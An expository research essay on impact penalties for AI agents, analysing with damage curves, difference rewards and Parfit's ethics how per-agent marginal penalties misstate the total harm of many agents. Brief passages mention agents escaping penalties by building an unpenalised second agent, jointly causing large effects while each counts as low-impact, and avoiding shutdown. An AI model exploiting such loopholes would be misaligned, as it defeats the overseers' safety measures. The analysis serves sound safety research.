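# When penalties on each AI agent's marginal impact undercount or overcount the harm done by many agents

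## Impact penalties and the total harm of many agents

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher numerical reward. Whoever writes that reward will leave things out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks the people nearby. If the reward counts only travel time, speeding through earns the car the highest reward. They call such results negative side effects and think it infeasible to anticipate them all at design time. An impact penalty lets the designer discourage disturbances in general without listing each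 one.

Researchers first studied this worry in small simulated worlds, but it has persisted beyond them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces it from reinforcement learning to agents built on language models, where researchers have mostly looked for risky actions during testing, for instance by replacing an agent's real tools with simulated ones.

Most of this work is about a single agent. When an operator runs a hundred copies of an agent, each copy's penalty can correctly measure the difference that copy makes, yet the penalties can add up to far less or far more than the harm the copies do together.

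### How a penalty enters the reward

Most published proposals fit one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as follows:

$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{(distance of the actual world from a baseline)}$$

The baseline is an imagined course of events, usually one in which the agent does nothing. The simplest of the several baselines designers have tried is the world as it was when the agent started. But this baseline penalizes the agent for everything that has changed since, including the movement of a clock's hands and whatever other agents did. If a hundred agents jointly wreck something, each is penalized for all the damage.

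A second baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent never acted. This baseline avoids penalizing the agent for what other agents do, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase broke in the baseline world and an intact vase therefore counts as impact. The usual fix is to compare acting with not acting at every step, starting from the current state.

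The weight λ (lambda) sets how much task reward the agent loses for each unit of impact. If the weight is too low, the agent can do damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the weight as μ and consider starting it very high, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a designer might go through a million useless settings and then skip the safe range with the next small reduction. Nobody has quite solved this problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the limitations of attainable utility preservation, one of the main methods.

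### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced that method. Its premise is that an action with large side effects will usually make many unrelated goals easier or harder to reach, so a designer can detect the side effects without naming them. With the scaling that they used in their experiments, the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

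Here s is the current state of the world, a is the action being considered, ∅ is doing nothing, and R(s,a) is the reward for the task. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s,a) is the value the agent could still achieve on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted slightly. The numerator adds up how far Q_i(s,a) is from Q_i(s,∅) over all the auxiliary goals. The denominator turns this sum into a proportion, so the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards cancels out.

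Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner on the way to the target would change them to 4 and 11. These shifts of 6 and 1 add up to 7/20 of the original total, so at λ = 0.67 (the default in the experiments) the penalty reduces a task reward of 1 to about 0.77. A detour that leaves the values at 9.5 and 10 keeps about 0.98, so the agent takes the detour. The penalty counts the gain on the second goal just as it would count a loss. Turner and his co-authors chose absolute change because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and they wanted to penalize that heavily.

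The experiments used five small grid worlds, each with exactly one learning agent. An ordinary learner caused the unwanted side effect in three of them, while the full version of the proposed agent avoided it in all five. One world includes a human who paces back and forth, but the experiment treats the human as part of the environment, like the crate.

The formula also has no term for what would happen if several agents held back together. Both terms inside the bars start from the same state and run forward under the same laws, which include whatever other agents do. Turner and colleagues want the comparison to allow for other agents' responses, so those agents may react differently to an action than to inaction. But the other agents are all present in both terms and follow the same rules in each.

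### The damage function

Impact and harm are different things, and a bad measure of impact causes trouble even with one agent. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that pays for the mass of its waste and therefore picks the reaction that produces the least waste, even though that waste is toxic. We can rule out this problem by assuming that the penalty measures harm exactly, in the same units as the task reward, with λ equal to 1. We can also assume that the agents are interchangeable and that each agent's decision leaves the others' behaviour unchanged. Any remaining gap between penalties and harm then comes from there being many agents.

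Suppose 100 agents all call one shared service, such as a database that a company's staff also use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists exhausted resources and denial of service through uncoordinated tool calls among the failures of multi-agent systems. Let the damage function D(k) be the total harm when k agents act, measured here in minutes of staff time lost per hour, with D(0) = 0. Three quantities follow from this function.

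Marginal harm is D(k) − D(k−1), the harm that would be avoided if one of the k agents did not act and the others still did. An ideal impact penalty with an inaction baseline equals this amount. The average share is D(k)/k, the total harm divided equally among the agents that act. Stand-alone harm is D(1), the harm one agent causes alone, which a developer would find by testing a single copy in isolation.

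The three can differ widely. In the table, the first service slows down steadily, with D(k) = k²/10. The second works perfectly until 50 agents call it, then crashes for everyone.

| Minutes of staff time lost per hour | Slowing service | Crashing service |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm, D(100) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marginal harm, D(100) − D(99) | 19.9 | 0 |
| Average share, D(100)/100 | 10 | 10 |
| Stand-alone harm, D(1) | 0.1 | 0 |
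| Sum of 100 marginal penalties | 1,990 | 0 |

The staff lose 1,000 minutes with either service. With one, the penalties add up to about twice the harm. With the other, every agent's penalty is zero, because the service would still be down if any single agent had stayed away. Whether the penalties total more or less than the harm depends on the curvature of D.

### The same quantity in multi-agent learning

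Researchers who train teams of agents had arrived at this subtraction two decades before attainable utility preservation, and from the opposite side. They wanted to reward agents for what they contributed to a team. In 1999 Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed paying each agent the team's score minus the score with that agent's state clamped to a fixed value such as zero. They called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be had he never lived. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* places it in a wider family of "difference utilities", and the usual name today is the difference reward. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the standard notation:

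$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

G is the outcome for the whole team, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is z without agent i's contribution. (The D on the left is the difference reward, not the damage function.) If the team's outcome is the negative of the harm, G = −D(k), then the difference reward is −[D(k) − D(k−1)]. This is the negative of the marginal harm, so an ideal impact penalty is a difference reward for damage.

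Wolpert and colleagues hold the other agents' actions fixed when they clamp an agent and recompute the score, whereas the comparison in attainable utility preservation lets the others react. The two methods agree when the others would act the same way regardless, as in the database example. Clamping is still in use. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) replaces the absent agent's action with one drawn from that agent's past experience.

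### Impact budgets

In a 2018 online discussion, Alex Turner, first author on the attainable-utility paper, said that under a good definition of low impact, the joint impact of several interacting low-impact agents should not exceed the sum of their impact budgets. An agent's budget is the most impact that the penalty lets it have.

It is an early and clear statement of the worry, but it leaves open how to measure an agent's budget, and whether the condition holds can depend on that choice. The condition fails badly for the slowing service when each agent is measured alone, because the 100 budgets sum to 10 minutes and the harm is 1,000. The same population passes when each agent is measured among the other 99, because the budgets then sum to 1,990 minutes.

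Armstrong and Levinstein had raised the problem slightly earlier. Among the known issues with their approach, they list the risk that a series of AIs has a large impact together although each has a low impact alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, which they call a patch. It looks like a weak one, because elsewhere in the paper they use much the same device to produce a large joint effect on purpose. Two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one computing the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI's impact is measured only for the case where the other is switched off. The laser misses in that case, so each counts as low-impact, but when both are on, the asteroid is deflected. Two agents that would do no harm alone could do great damage together in the same way.

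Later work on impact measures mostly made little progress on this question. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that existing studies concern a single agent's effects, and they list multi-agent side effects as an open question. Lindner and colleagues set out challenges concerning the baseline, the distance measure and the weight λ, but do not include the total harm of many penalised agents. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an agent that escapes its penalty by building a second agent whose actions the penalty does not cover. Many properly penalised agents can do joint harm even if none of them uses this loophole. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may still produce disastrous outcomes together. This is a reason to care about total harm, but it does not provide a method for computing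 it.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) comes closest to an answer. It studies robots that do little or no harm singly but block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor computes the joint penalty and divides it among the robots by blame. A robot's blame grows with the amount by which that robot alone could have reduced the penalty, and the monitor rescales the blames so that they sum to the joint penalty. If no single robot could have helped, each gets an equal share. This method replaces budgets with a division of the penalty after the fact, and it lacks the guarantee that Turner's condition builds into the definition of low impact.

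### Counting harm and restraining agents

Even if the penalties don't add up to the harm, they can still leave the right number of agents acting when the gains from acting are weighed against the harm. An experiment by Wolpert and colleagues shows how this can happen.

In a simulation, 168 agents each chose one night of the week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y·e^(−y/6) to the group, which peaks at six visitors and falls towards zero as more agents come. The agents learned under three rewards: an equal share of the value of the night they chose, the value of the whole week, or the difference their own presence made. Under the difference reward, they converged on the best possible outcome. Equal shares did worst, and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, which also covers the bar problem, reports that results under equal shares got worse as the agents learned.

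The formula explains what happened when all seven nights mattered equally. Under equal shares, anyone in a fuller bar does better by moving to an emptier one, so the crowd settles at 24 a night. The week is then worth about 3.1, and the shares sum to exactly that total. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. In that arrangement the difference rewards sum to only about 1.2, less than a tenth of the value the agents produced.

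These are rewards for a benefit, but the same reasoning applies to penalties for a harm. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that any action that improves an agent's difference reward also improves the team's outcome. Marginal penalties can therefore badly misstate the total harm and still give each agent, considered one at a time, the right incentive to act or hold back.

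## How the shape of the damage curve sets the gap between marginal and average harm

Let the agents start acting one at a time, and write m_j for D(j) − D(j−1), the harm that the j-th agent adds. Because D(0) = 0, these additions sum to the total:

$$D(k) = m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_k$$

The average share, D(k)/k, is therefore the mean of these k numbers, and the marginal harm is the last of them, m_k. If each agent adds less harm than the one before (saturating harm), m_k is the smallest of the numbers and lies below the mean, so k penalties of m_k each add up to less than D(k). If each agent adds more than the one before (rising harm), m_k is the largest and lies above the mean, so the penalties add up to more than D(k). If every agent adds the same amount, the penalties add up to exactly D(k).

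Any agent can count as the "last" one, because the agents are interchangeable and may all act at once. Removing any one of them while the others keep running reduces harm by m_k, so every agent's penalty is m_k. No agent's penalty includes the amounts m_1 through m_{k-1}, which make up the rest of the total harm.

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) compare average and marginal shares for agents that use the same resource. If j agents get a total value of w(j) from the resource, an equal-share rule gives each of them w(j)/j, and a marginal-contribution rule gives each w(j) − w(j−1). They note that the equal-share rule is the only rule of this type whose amounts always sum to w(j). For identical agents, this is because j equal amounts sum to w(j) only if each is w(j)/j.

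### Damage elasticity

The proof gives the direction of the gap but not its size. If each agent is a small part of the population, we can treat the number of agents as a continuous quantity x and the marginal harm as the slope D′(x). The ratio of marginal harm to average share is then

$$\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)/x} = \frac{x\,D'(x)}{D(x)}$$

The ratio of marginal to average harm is the damage elasticity, the percentage by which total harm rises when activity rises by one per cent. Economists use the same ratio for a firm's output, where a value above 1 means increasing returns to scale. The penalties sum to x·D′(x), which equals the elasticity times the total harm.

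For a power curve D = cx^a, the slope is acx^(a−1) and the elasticity equals a at every population size. The penalties therefore add up to the harm multiplied by a, whatever the value of c. They total half the harm if the curve is a square root and twice the harm if it is a square. An operator could estimate a by doubling the fleet, which multiplies harm by 2^a. If harm triples, a is about 1.58 and the penalties exceed the harm by nearly 60 per cent. This estimate assumes that a power curve fits over that range. On any other kind of curve, the elasticity changes with the number of agents.

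When the same agents cause several kinds of harm, the elasticity of the total harm is the average of the separate elasticities, each weighted by its share of the harm. A fleet that causes 1,000 units of square-root harm and 1,000 units of squared harm has an elasticity of 1.25. Marginal penalties undercount the square-root harm by 500 units and overcount the squared harm by 1,000, so the errors partly cancel.

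The approximation is accurate only when each agent contributes a small share of the total activity. For k equal agents on a power curve, the exact ratio of marginal to average harm is k[1 − (1 − 1/k)^a], which simplifies to 2 − 1/k when a = 2. That is 1 for a single agent, 1.5 for two, 1.9 for ten and 1.99 for a hundred. A single agent's marginal harm equals the total harm, so a test with one agent can't reveal the gap.

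### Four curves with the same total

In every column of the table, 100 agents cause 1,000 units of harm in total, but the columns differ in how much each agent adds. In the step column, the 60th agent adds all 1,000 units and the other 99 add none.

| 100 agents | D = 100√k | D = 10k | D = k²/10 | Step of 1,000 at the 60th agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
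| Average share | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Last agent, D(100) − D(99) | 5.0 | 10 | 19.9 | 0 |
| First agent, D(1) | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum of 100 last-agent penalties | 501 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 0 |
| Sum of 100 first-agent penalties | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

An auditor who knew only the size of the fleet and the total harm could not tell these columns apart.

The first-agent row shows the harm each agent would do alone, and it errs in the opposite direction from the last-agent row. On the square-root curve, penalties based on stand-alone harm add up to ten times the total harm, while penalties based on the harm each agent adds to that of the other 99 add up to half of it. On the squared curve, which describes the slowing service, the two totals are 1 per cent and 199 per cent of the harm. The same proof covers both rows, because the first agent's addition is the largest when successive additions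 shrink and the smallest when they grow.

The step curve breaks this pattern because the harm each additional agent adds neither shrinks nor grows steadily. Both measurements are zero, and the harm persists until 41 of the 100 agents hold back together.

The two errors also scale differently with fleet size. On a power curve, the first-agent penalties sum to k^(1−a) times the harm. With 10,000 agents, they would sum to 100 times the harm on the square-root curve and 1/10,000 of the harm on the squared curve. The last-agent penalties would still sum to about half the harm on the square-root curve and about twice the harm on the squared curve. In a large fleet, where the designer measured the penalty can therefore matter more than how sharply the curve bends.

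### Training alone, deploying together

This matters because designers often train agents alone and deploy them together. The experiments with attainable utility preservation each had one learning agent, so their penalties were first-agent penalties. If a designer deploys a hundred copies of such an agent without retraining, their behaviour still reflects those penalties. A designer who knows that harm rises steeply with the number of agents might expect marginal penalties to overcount and lower λ to compensate. But if the agent was trained alone on the squared curve, its penalties already undercount the harm a hundredfold, and lowering λ makes the undercount worse.

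Some recent training methods instead measure an agent's marginal impact with the other agents present. *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) trains a team on difference rewards and then lets each agent act on its own. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one language-model agent out of a recorded run and credits that agent with the change in reward. A penalty built this way would be a last-agent penalty, but only for a group the same size as the one in training.

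Suppose training uses 10 agents and deployment uses 100. On the square-root curve, the last of the 10 agents adds 16.2 to the damage, so penalties based on that figure would total about 1,620 across 100 agents, an overcount. On the squared curve, the last of the 10 adds 1.9, so the penalties would total 190, an undercount. Both errors are in the same direction as they would be if training used a single agent. As the number of training agents grows towards 100, each error shrinks to zero and then changes sign. The total would be about right with 25 training agents on the square-root curve and about 50 on the squared curve, but a designer seems unlikely to choose either number by accident.

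An agent's marginal impact also changes when other agents change what they do. *Choose Your Battles* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2025) models agents that share tasks with diminishing returns, where extra effort by one agent lowers the marginal contributions of the others. Similarly, when harm saturates, an agent's marginal penalty falls as the others do more damage. On the square-root curve, the penalty drops from 5.0 to 3.5 when the fleet grows from 100 agents to 200.

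### Why local curvature can mislead

The proof that penalties overcount requires each agent to add more harm than the one before, starting from the first. An upward bend in the damage curve at the current number of agents isn't enough to establish this, because the curve may have bent differently when there were fewer agents.

Suppose the first agent to touch a system sets off an audit that costs 100, and k agents cause a further k²/100 of damage. Total harm is then D(k) = 100 + k²/100 for k ≥ 1, with D(0) = 0. From the third agent on, each agent adds more than the one before, so the curve is convex from k = 1 onward. At k = 50 the total is 125 and the average share is 2.5, but the marginal harm is only 0.99. The penalties sum to about 50, or about 40 per cent of the harm. They include nothing for the audit, because the other 49 agents would have set it off anyway.

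The correct test compares the slopes of two lines through the point on the damage curve above k. The line from the origin to that point has slope D(k)/k, the average share. The slope of the tangent is the marginal harm, at least for small agents. The penalties overcount if the tangent is steeper than the line from the origin and undercount if it is shallower.

Economics students learn this as a fact about a firm's costs. In CORE Econ's *Leibniz 7.3.1*, a textbook supplement, marginal cost rises with each unit of output but stays below average cost until the firm reaches 40 units. The supplement's general rule is that marginal cost minus average cost has the same sign as the slope of the average cost curve. The rule is exact for whole agents, because a new number raises the mean of a list only if it is above that mean. An operator can therefore look at harm per agent instead of curvature.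 If harm per agent rises when one more agent joins, marginal penalties overcount at the new size, and if it falls, they undercount. In the audit example, it falls until the hundredth agent, and overcounting begins with the 101st.

Bruckner and Ostrow (1962), in *Some Function Classes Related to the Class of Convex Functions*, consider curves that start at zero and never go negative. They call such a curve starshaped if f(αx) ≤ αf(x) for every α between 0 and 1. For a damage curve, this means that half the activity does at most half the harm, for example. They show that this is equivalent to f(x)/x increasing, and also to f′(x) ≥ f(x)/x everywhere, which is the tangent test at every point. Every convex curve of this kind is starshaped, but some starshaped curves are not convex. So marginal penalties never undercount at any population size exactly when the damage curve is starshaped, even if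 it is not convex.

One of their examples, f(x) = x² − x³, is also a useful S-shaped curve. It is convex only up to x = 1/3, but f(x)/x keeps rising until x = 1/2. Rescaled for a fleet of up to 100 agents, it becomes D(k) = 0.3k² − 0.002k³, which reaches 1,000 at k = 100. This curve is convex up to its inflection point at 50 agents.

| Agents acting | Total harm | Average share | Marginal harm | Sum of penalties |
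|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 216 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 374 |
| 60 | 648 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 867 |
| 90 | 972 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 507 |

At 60 agents the damage curve is already flattening, but the penalties still overcount the harm by a third. They switch from overcounting to undercounting at about 75 agents, 1.5 times the number at the inflection point. Harm per agent is the same at 60 and 90 agents, but the penalties overcount at 60, where it is still rising, and undercount at 90, where it is falling.

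Rearranging the sum from the proof shows why the crossover comes late:

$$k\,m_k - D(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} j\,(m_{j+1} - m_j)$$

The left side is the overcount. Each term on the right is the change in added harm from one agent to the next, multiplied by the number of agents already acting. If the curve bends upwards for the first 50 agents, the sum is positive, and the penalties start to undercount only after later downward bends cancel it. This takes 25 more agents rather than 50, because later changes are multiplied by larger numbers. In the audit example, the first term is a drop of almost 100 from the first agent to the second, and it takes 100 agents for the small rises that follow to make up for it.

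### Agents that differ

Real fleets mix agents with different tools and tasks, so the number of agents no longer determines the harm. Let D(S) be the harm when the set S of agents acts. In place of saturating harm, we now have submodular harm, where any given agent adds no more harm when more of the others are acting. In place of rising harm, we have supermodular harm, where any given agent adds at least as much. Paccagnan and Marden connect these definitions to the shapes of curves. If each agent uses some selection of resources, the total is submodular when the value curves on all the resources are concave, and supermodular when they are all convex.

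*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows that if each agent's contribution is a single fixed number, the contributions add up to the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact. If an agent's contribution can instead depend on which agents are already present, the contributions add up to the group's value in any order of arrival.

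That gives the proof for unlike agents. Put the full set N in any order and add up what each agent contributes on arrival, which yields D(N). If harm is submodular, an agent's contribution on arrival is at least what it would add with everyone else present, and at most what it would do alone. Summing over the agents gives

$$\sum_{i}\left[D(N) - D(N\setminus i)\right] \;\le\; D(N) \;\le\; \sum_{i} D(\{i\})$$

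Here N∖i is the full set without agent i. Both inequalities reverse for supermodular harm.

Overlapping damage is the simplest submodular case. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that when a team's value is the sum of the distinct items it secures, an agent's marginal contribution is the value of the items that it alone secures. Suppose agent A deletes files 1 to 4, B deletes files 3 to 5, and C deletes files 5 and 6. Under marginal penalties, A is penalized for files 1 and 2, C for file 6, and B for nothing, although it deleted three files. The marginal penalties sum to 3 and the stand-alone penalties to 9, while the agents deleted six files in total.

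When harm is submodular, how far marginal penalties can fall short depends on the harm's total curvature. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, define total curvature as the largest proportional drop from what an element adds alone to what it adds alongside others. It is 0 if contributions add up, and 1 if some element that has value alone adds nothing alongside certain others, as with agent B here. In their study of drones that monitor roads, four drones can together cover every road that a fifth can see, so the fifth adds nothing. If the total curvature of the harm is c, marginal penalties must recover at least a fraction 1 − c of it, because each penalty is at least 1 − c times the agent's stand-alone harm, and the stand-alone harms sum to at least the total. This bound can be very loose.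 For 100 agents on the square-root curve, c is about 0.95, so the bound guarantees only 5 per cent of the harm, while the penalties recover half.

The simplest case of supermodular harm is a pair of agents that produce nothing alone and one unit together. Removing either agent loses the whole unit, so their marginal figures sum to 2. Ben-Gal and Tong use such a pair to show that fixed numbers fail. The two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid are also such a pair.

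*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example of a warehouse team with three agents. The example concerns output, but the arithmetic is the same for damage. The first two agents produce 10 each alone, and the third produces 4. The first two together produce 26, either of them with the third produces 16, and all three produce 36. Each agent adds more when more of the others are present, so the value is supermodular. The difference rewards are 20, 20 and 10, which sum to 50, more than the actual 36. The stand-alone values sum to only 24.

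Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples is less tidy. Working separately, the three agents have outputs of 4, 4 and 1. Whichever two of them team up, they earn a bonus of 3 over their separate outputs, and the full team earns another 2 beyond that, for a total of 9 + 3 + 2 = 14. Without the first agent the other two produce 8, and the same holds for the second. Without the third, the remaining pair produces 11. The difference rewards are therefore 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15, one more than the team produced. (The Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over all orders of arrival, does sum to 14.)

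Garrido-Merchán attributes the surplus to complementarities that the marginal contributions count twice, but a three-way effect also matters. The agents individually contribute 9, and the three pair bonuses of 3 add another 9, so the total would be 18 if every bonus still applied with all three agents present. The actual total is 14, which implies a three-way correction of −4. Removing an agent removes every joint effect it takes part in, so the three difference rewards together count each pair bonus twice and the correction three times, giving 9 + 18 − 12 = 15.

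This team is not supermodular, because the first agent adds 4 alone, 7 with one other agent, and 6 with both others. The difference rewards still overshoot after its contribution starts to fall, much as the penalties on the S-shaped curve still overcount at 60 agents. Supermodularity is therefore sufficient for an overcount but not necessary.

Garrido-Merchán also includes a majority vote, in which any two of three agents can secure one unit and a single agent can secure nothing. When all three act, every difference reward is zero because any one agent could drop out without changing the result. The stand-alone values are also zero. This is a small version of the step in the four-curve table, since an agent adds nothing alone, the full unit when one other agent acts, and nothing when two others act. Difference rewards are nonzero only when exactly two agents act, and the two rewards then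 sum to twice the unit the agents secured.

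## Harm that saturates or is overdetermined

An impact penalty is too small when other agents have already done, or would still do, most of the harm that one agent does, as in the majority vote. This can happen because little is left to damage, because each of several agents is enough to cause the harm alone, or because a second agent would do the same thing if the first did not.

### How marginal harm shrinks

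Suppose each agent picks 100 names at random from an old index of a shared drive's 1,000 files and deletes whichever of them still exist. A given file survives one agent with probability 0.9 and k agents with probability 0.9^k, so the expected harm is

$$D(k) = 1000\,(1 - 0.9^k)$$

and the k-th agent adds 100 × 0.9^(k−1). The last column of the table gives the weight λ at which the marginal penalties would add up to the harm.

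| Agents acting | Files lost | Average share | Marginal harm | Sum of penalties | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 651 | 65 | 39 | 387 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 995 | 20 | 0.57 | 29 | 35 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 3,400 |

On the square-root curve, the penalties added up to about half the harm in any large fleet. Here they add up to 59 per cent of the harm with ten agents and 3 per cent with fifty. As the fleet grows beyond ten agents, the total penalty falls, although more files disappear.

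Harm can also be overdetermined, meaning that all of it would still occur if any single agent had held back. If ten agents each send a command that wipes the whole drive, the drive is wiped even if one of them doesn't send it. The crash of the service was also overdetermined, because 100 agents were calling a database that fails at 50.

The case of a stand-by agent differs because only one agent acts. Suppose a scheduler gives a destructive job to agent A and would pass it to agent B if A refused. If B's behaviour is held fixed, as in Wolpert and colleagues' clamping, A's marginal harm is the whole loss. Attainable utility preservation lets B react. If A does nothing, B does the job a moment later, so the auxiliary goals lose nearly as much value either way and A's penalty covers little more than the delay. A scheduler that can replace any copy with another therefore routinely violates the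 simplifying assumption that one agent's decision leaves the others' behaviour unchanged.

### When any one of n agents suffices

In the extreme case, a single agent is enough to cause the full harm H, so D(0) = 0 and D(k) = H for every k ≥ 1. If n agents act, the average share of the harm is H/n, but each agent's marginal harm is H when n = 1 and zero when n ≥ 2. The penalties therefore add up to zero when two or more agents act, even though the full harm occurs.

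Raising λ can't fix this, because λ × 0 is zero for every λ. In the file example, a large enough λ does exist, but it would be useless in practice. The λ of 3,400 that makes the penalties match the harm for a hundred agents would give an agent working alone a penalty of about 340,000 for deleting 100 files. A designer would also have to know in advance how many agents will act, since the right λ for fifty agents is about a hundredth of the right λ for a hundred.

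With n agents that each suffice, the penalty also carries no information. An agent that wipes the drive alongside nine others gets a penalty of zero, and so does an agent that does nothing harmful at all. Any rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two alike. (Whether too many agents then act is a separate matter, since an agent that expects to be the only one still faces the full charge.)

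The harm shows up only in a different subtraction, D(n) − D(0), which removes all the agents at once.

### Parfit on what a group does together

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this problem for people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral arithmetic. He first rejects the average share as a guide to action. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. One of the four could instead leave and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would then step onto the platform. Leaving saves 110 people in total and staying saves only 100, so the marginal figure correctly favors leaving. The average share favors staying, because a quarter of the rescue is 25 lives rather than ten, but this is a mistake when a replacement is available.

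Parfit argues that looking only at the effect of each act is also a mistake. In his example, two people, X and Y, shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired. If only the difference made by each act counts, neither X nor Y has harmed the victim, which Parfit finds absurd.

In a second case, X gives the victim a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison works. Y would have done this even if X had done nothing. X's act makes no difference to the outcome and Y's act spares the victim some pain, so again neither act on its own leaves the victim worse off.

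He proposes that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, when it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In both cases the victim would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently, so X and Y together harm the victim.

This invites an objection about who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and nobody thinks Astaire had a part in the killing. Parfit replies that the group that does the harm is the smallest one for which it is true that the victim would have lived if all its members had acted differently. Astaire isn't a member, because the victim would have lived if just X and Y had acted differently.

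The word "smallest" also settles a third case. X poisons the victim as before. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that kills the victim at once, and Y does so only because the victim is about to die painfully. Had X not used the poison, Y would not have killed anyone, so the smallest group is X alone.

For n agents that each suffice, the smallest group is all n of them, and together they do harm H. So the test finds the harm that is missed by subtracting each agent separately. It is less helpful with the crashing service, where at least 51 of the 100 callers must hold back to keep the database running. Any 51 of them form a smallest group, so the test shows how many callers must hold back but not which ones. It also doesn't show how to divide H among the members, because Parfit was judging whether acts are wrong and had no need to set a charge for each. And if B is only standing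 by, the smallest group is A together with B, although B has done nothing yet. It seems odd to hold B responsible for the harm, but fairly sensible to hold whoever kept both agents ready responsible.

### Fine-particle air pollution

The examples so far use invented curves, but researchers have tried to measure one for fine-particle air pollution (PM2.5), which consists of airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Here, the concentration of PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre (μg/m³), takes the place of the number of agents, and deaths are the harm.

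Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall (2014), in *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, compared two curves that Daniel Krewski and colleagues had fitted to the same mortality data, from a large cohort that the American Cancer Society follows. In the log-linear fit, the logarithm of the risk of death rises in a straight line with the concentration C. In the log-log fit, it rises with the logarithm of C. The hazard ratio, which is the risk at a higher concentration divided by the risk at a lower one, is then

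$$\text{log-linear: } e^{\,0.005827\,(C_2 - C_1)} \qquad\qquad \text{log-log: } \left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{0.0827}$$

In the log-linear fit, an extra 10 μg/m³ always multiplies the risk by 1.060. In the log-log fit, it multiplies the risk by 1.095 when the concentration rises from 5 to 15 μg/m³, but by only 1.059 when it rises from 10 to 20. It is unclear why the body would respond less to the same increase when the concentration is already higher. Goodkind and colleagues relay a tentative suggestion that small doses may already saturate the biochemical processes involved.

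Suppose many small sources together raise the concentration from 5 to 20, and each pays for the risk its own pollution adds to that from the others. Under the log-log fit, the payments cover about 57 per cent of the total added risk. Under the log-linear fit, they cover about 104 per cent, because that curve bends very slightly upwards. Whether marginal charges undercount or overcount the harm therefore depends on which curve the analyst fits to the same data.

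Goodkind and colleagues conclude that a saturating curve justifies a stricter policy, even though the last unit of pollution does less harm than the ones before it. They simulated a region with many sources and many populated places 1,000 times and looked for the emissions cut with the largest net benefit. The best cut was 22 per cent under the log-linear fit and 38 per cent under the log-log fit. At those levels, the median damage from one more ton was $34,700 under the log-linear fit and $55,100 under the log-log fit.

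This is because the log-log curve is steeper where the air is already fairly clean. The two formulas give equal slopes of log-risk at about 14 μg/m³, and the log-log slope is larger below that. US air averaged 9.3 μg/m³ in 2012. So marginal harm can be low relative to the average share on one curve without being low in absolute terms.

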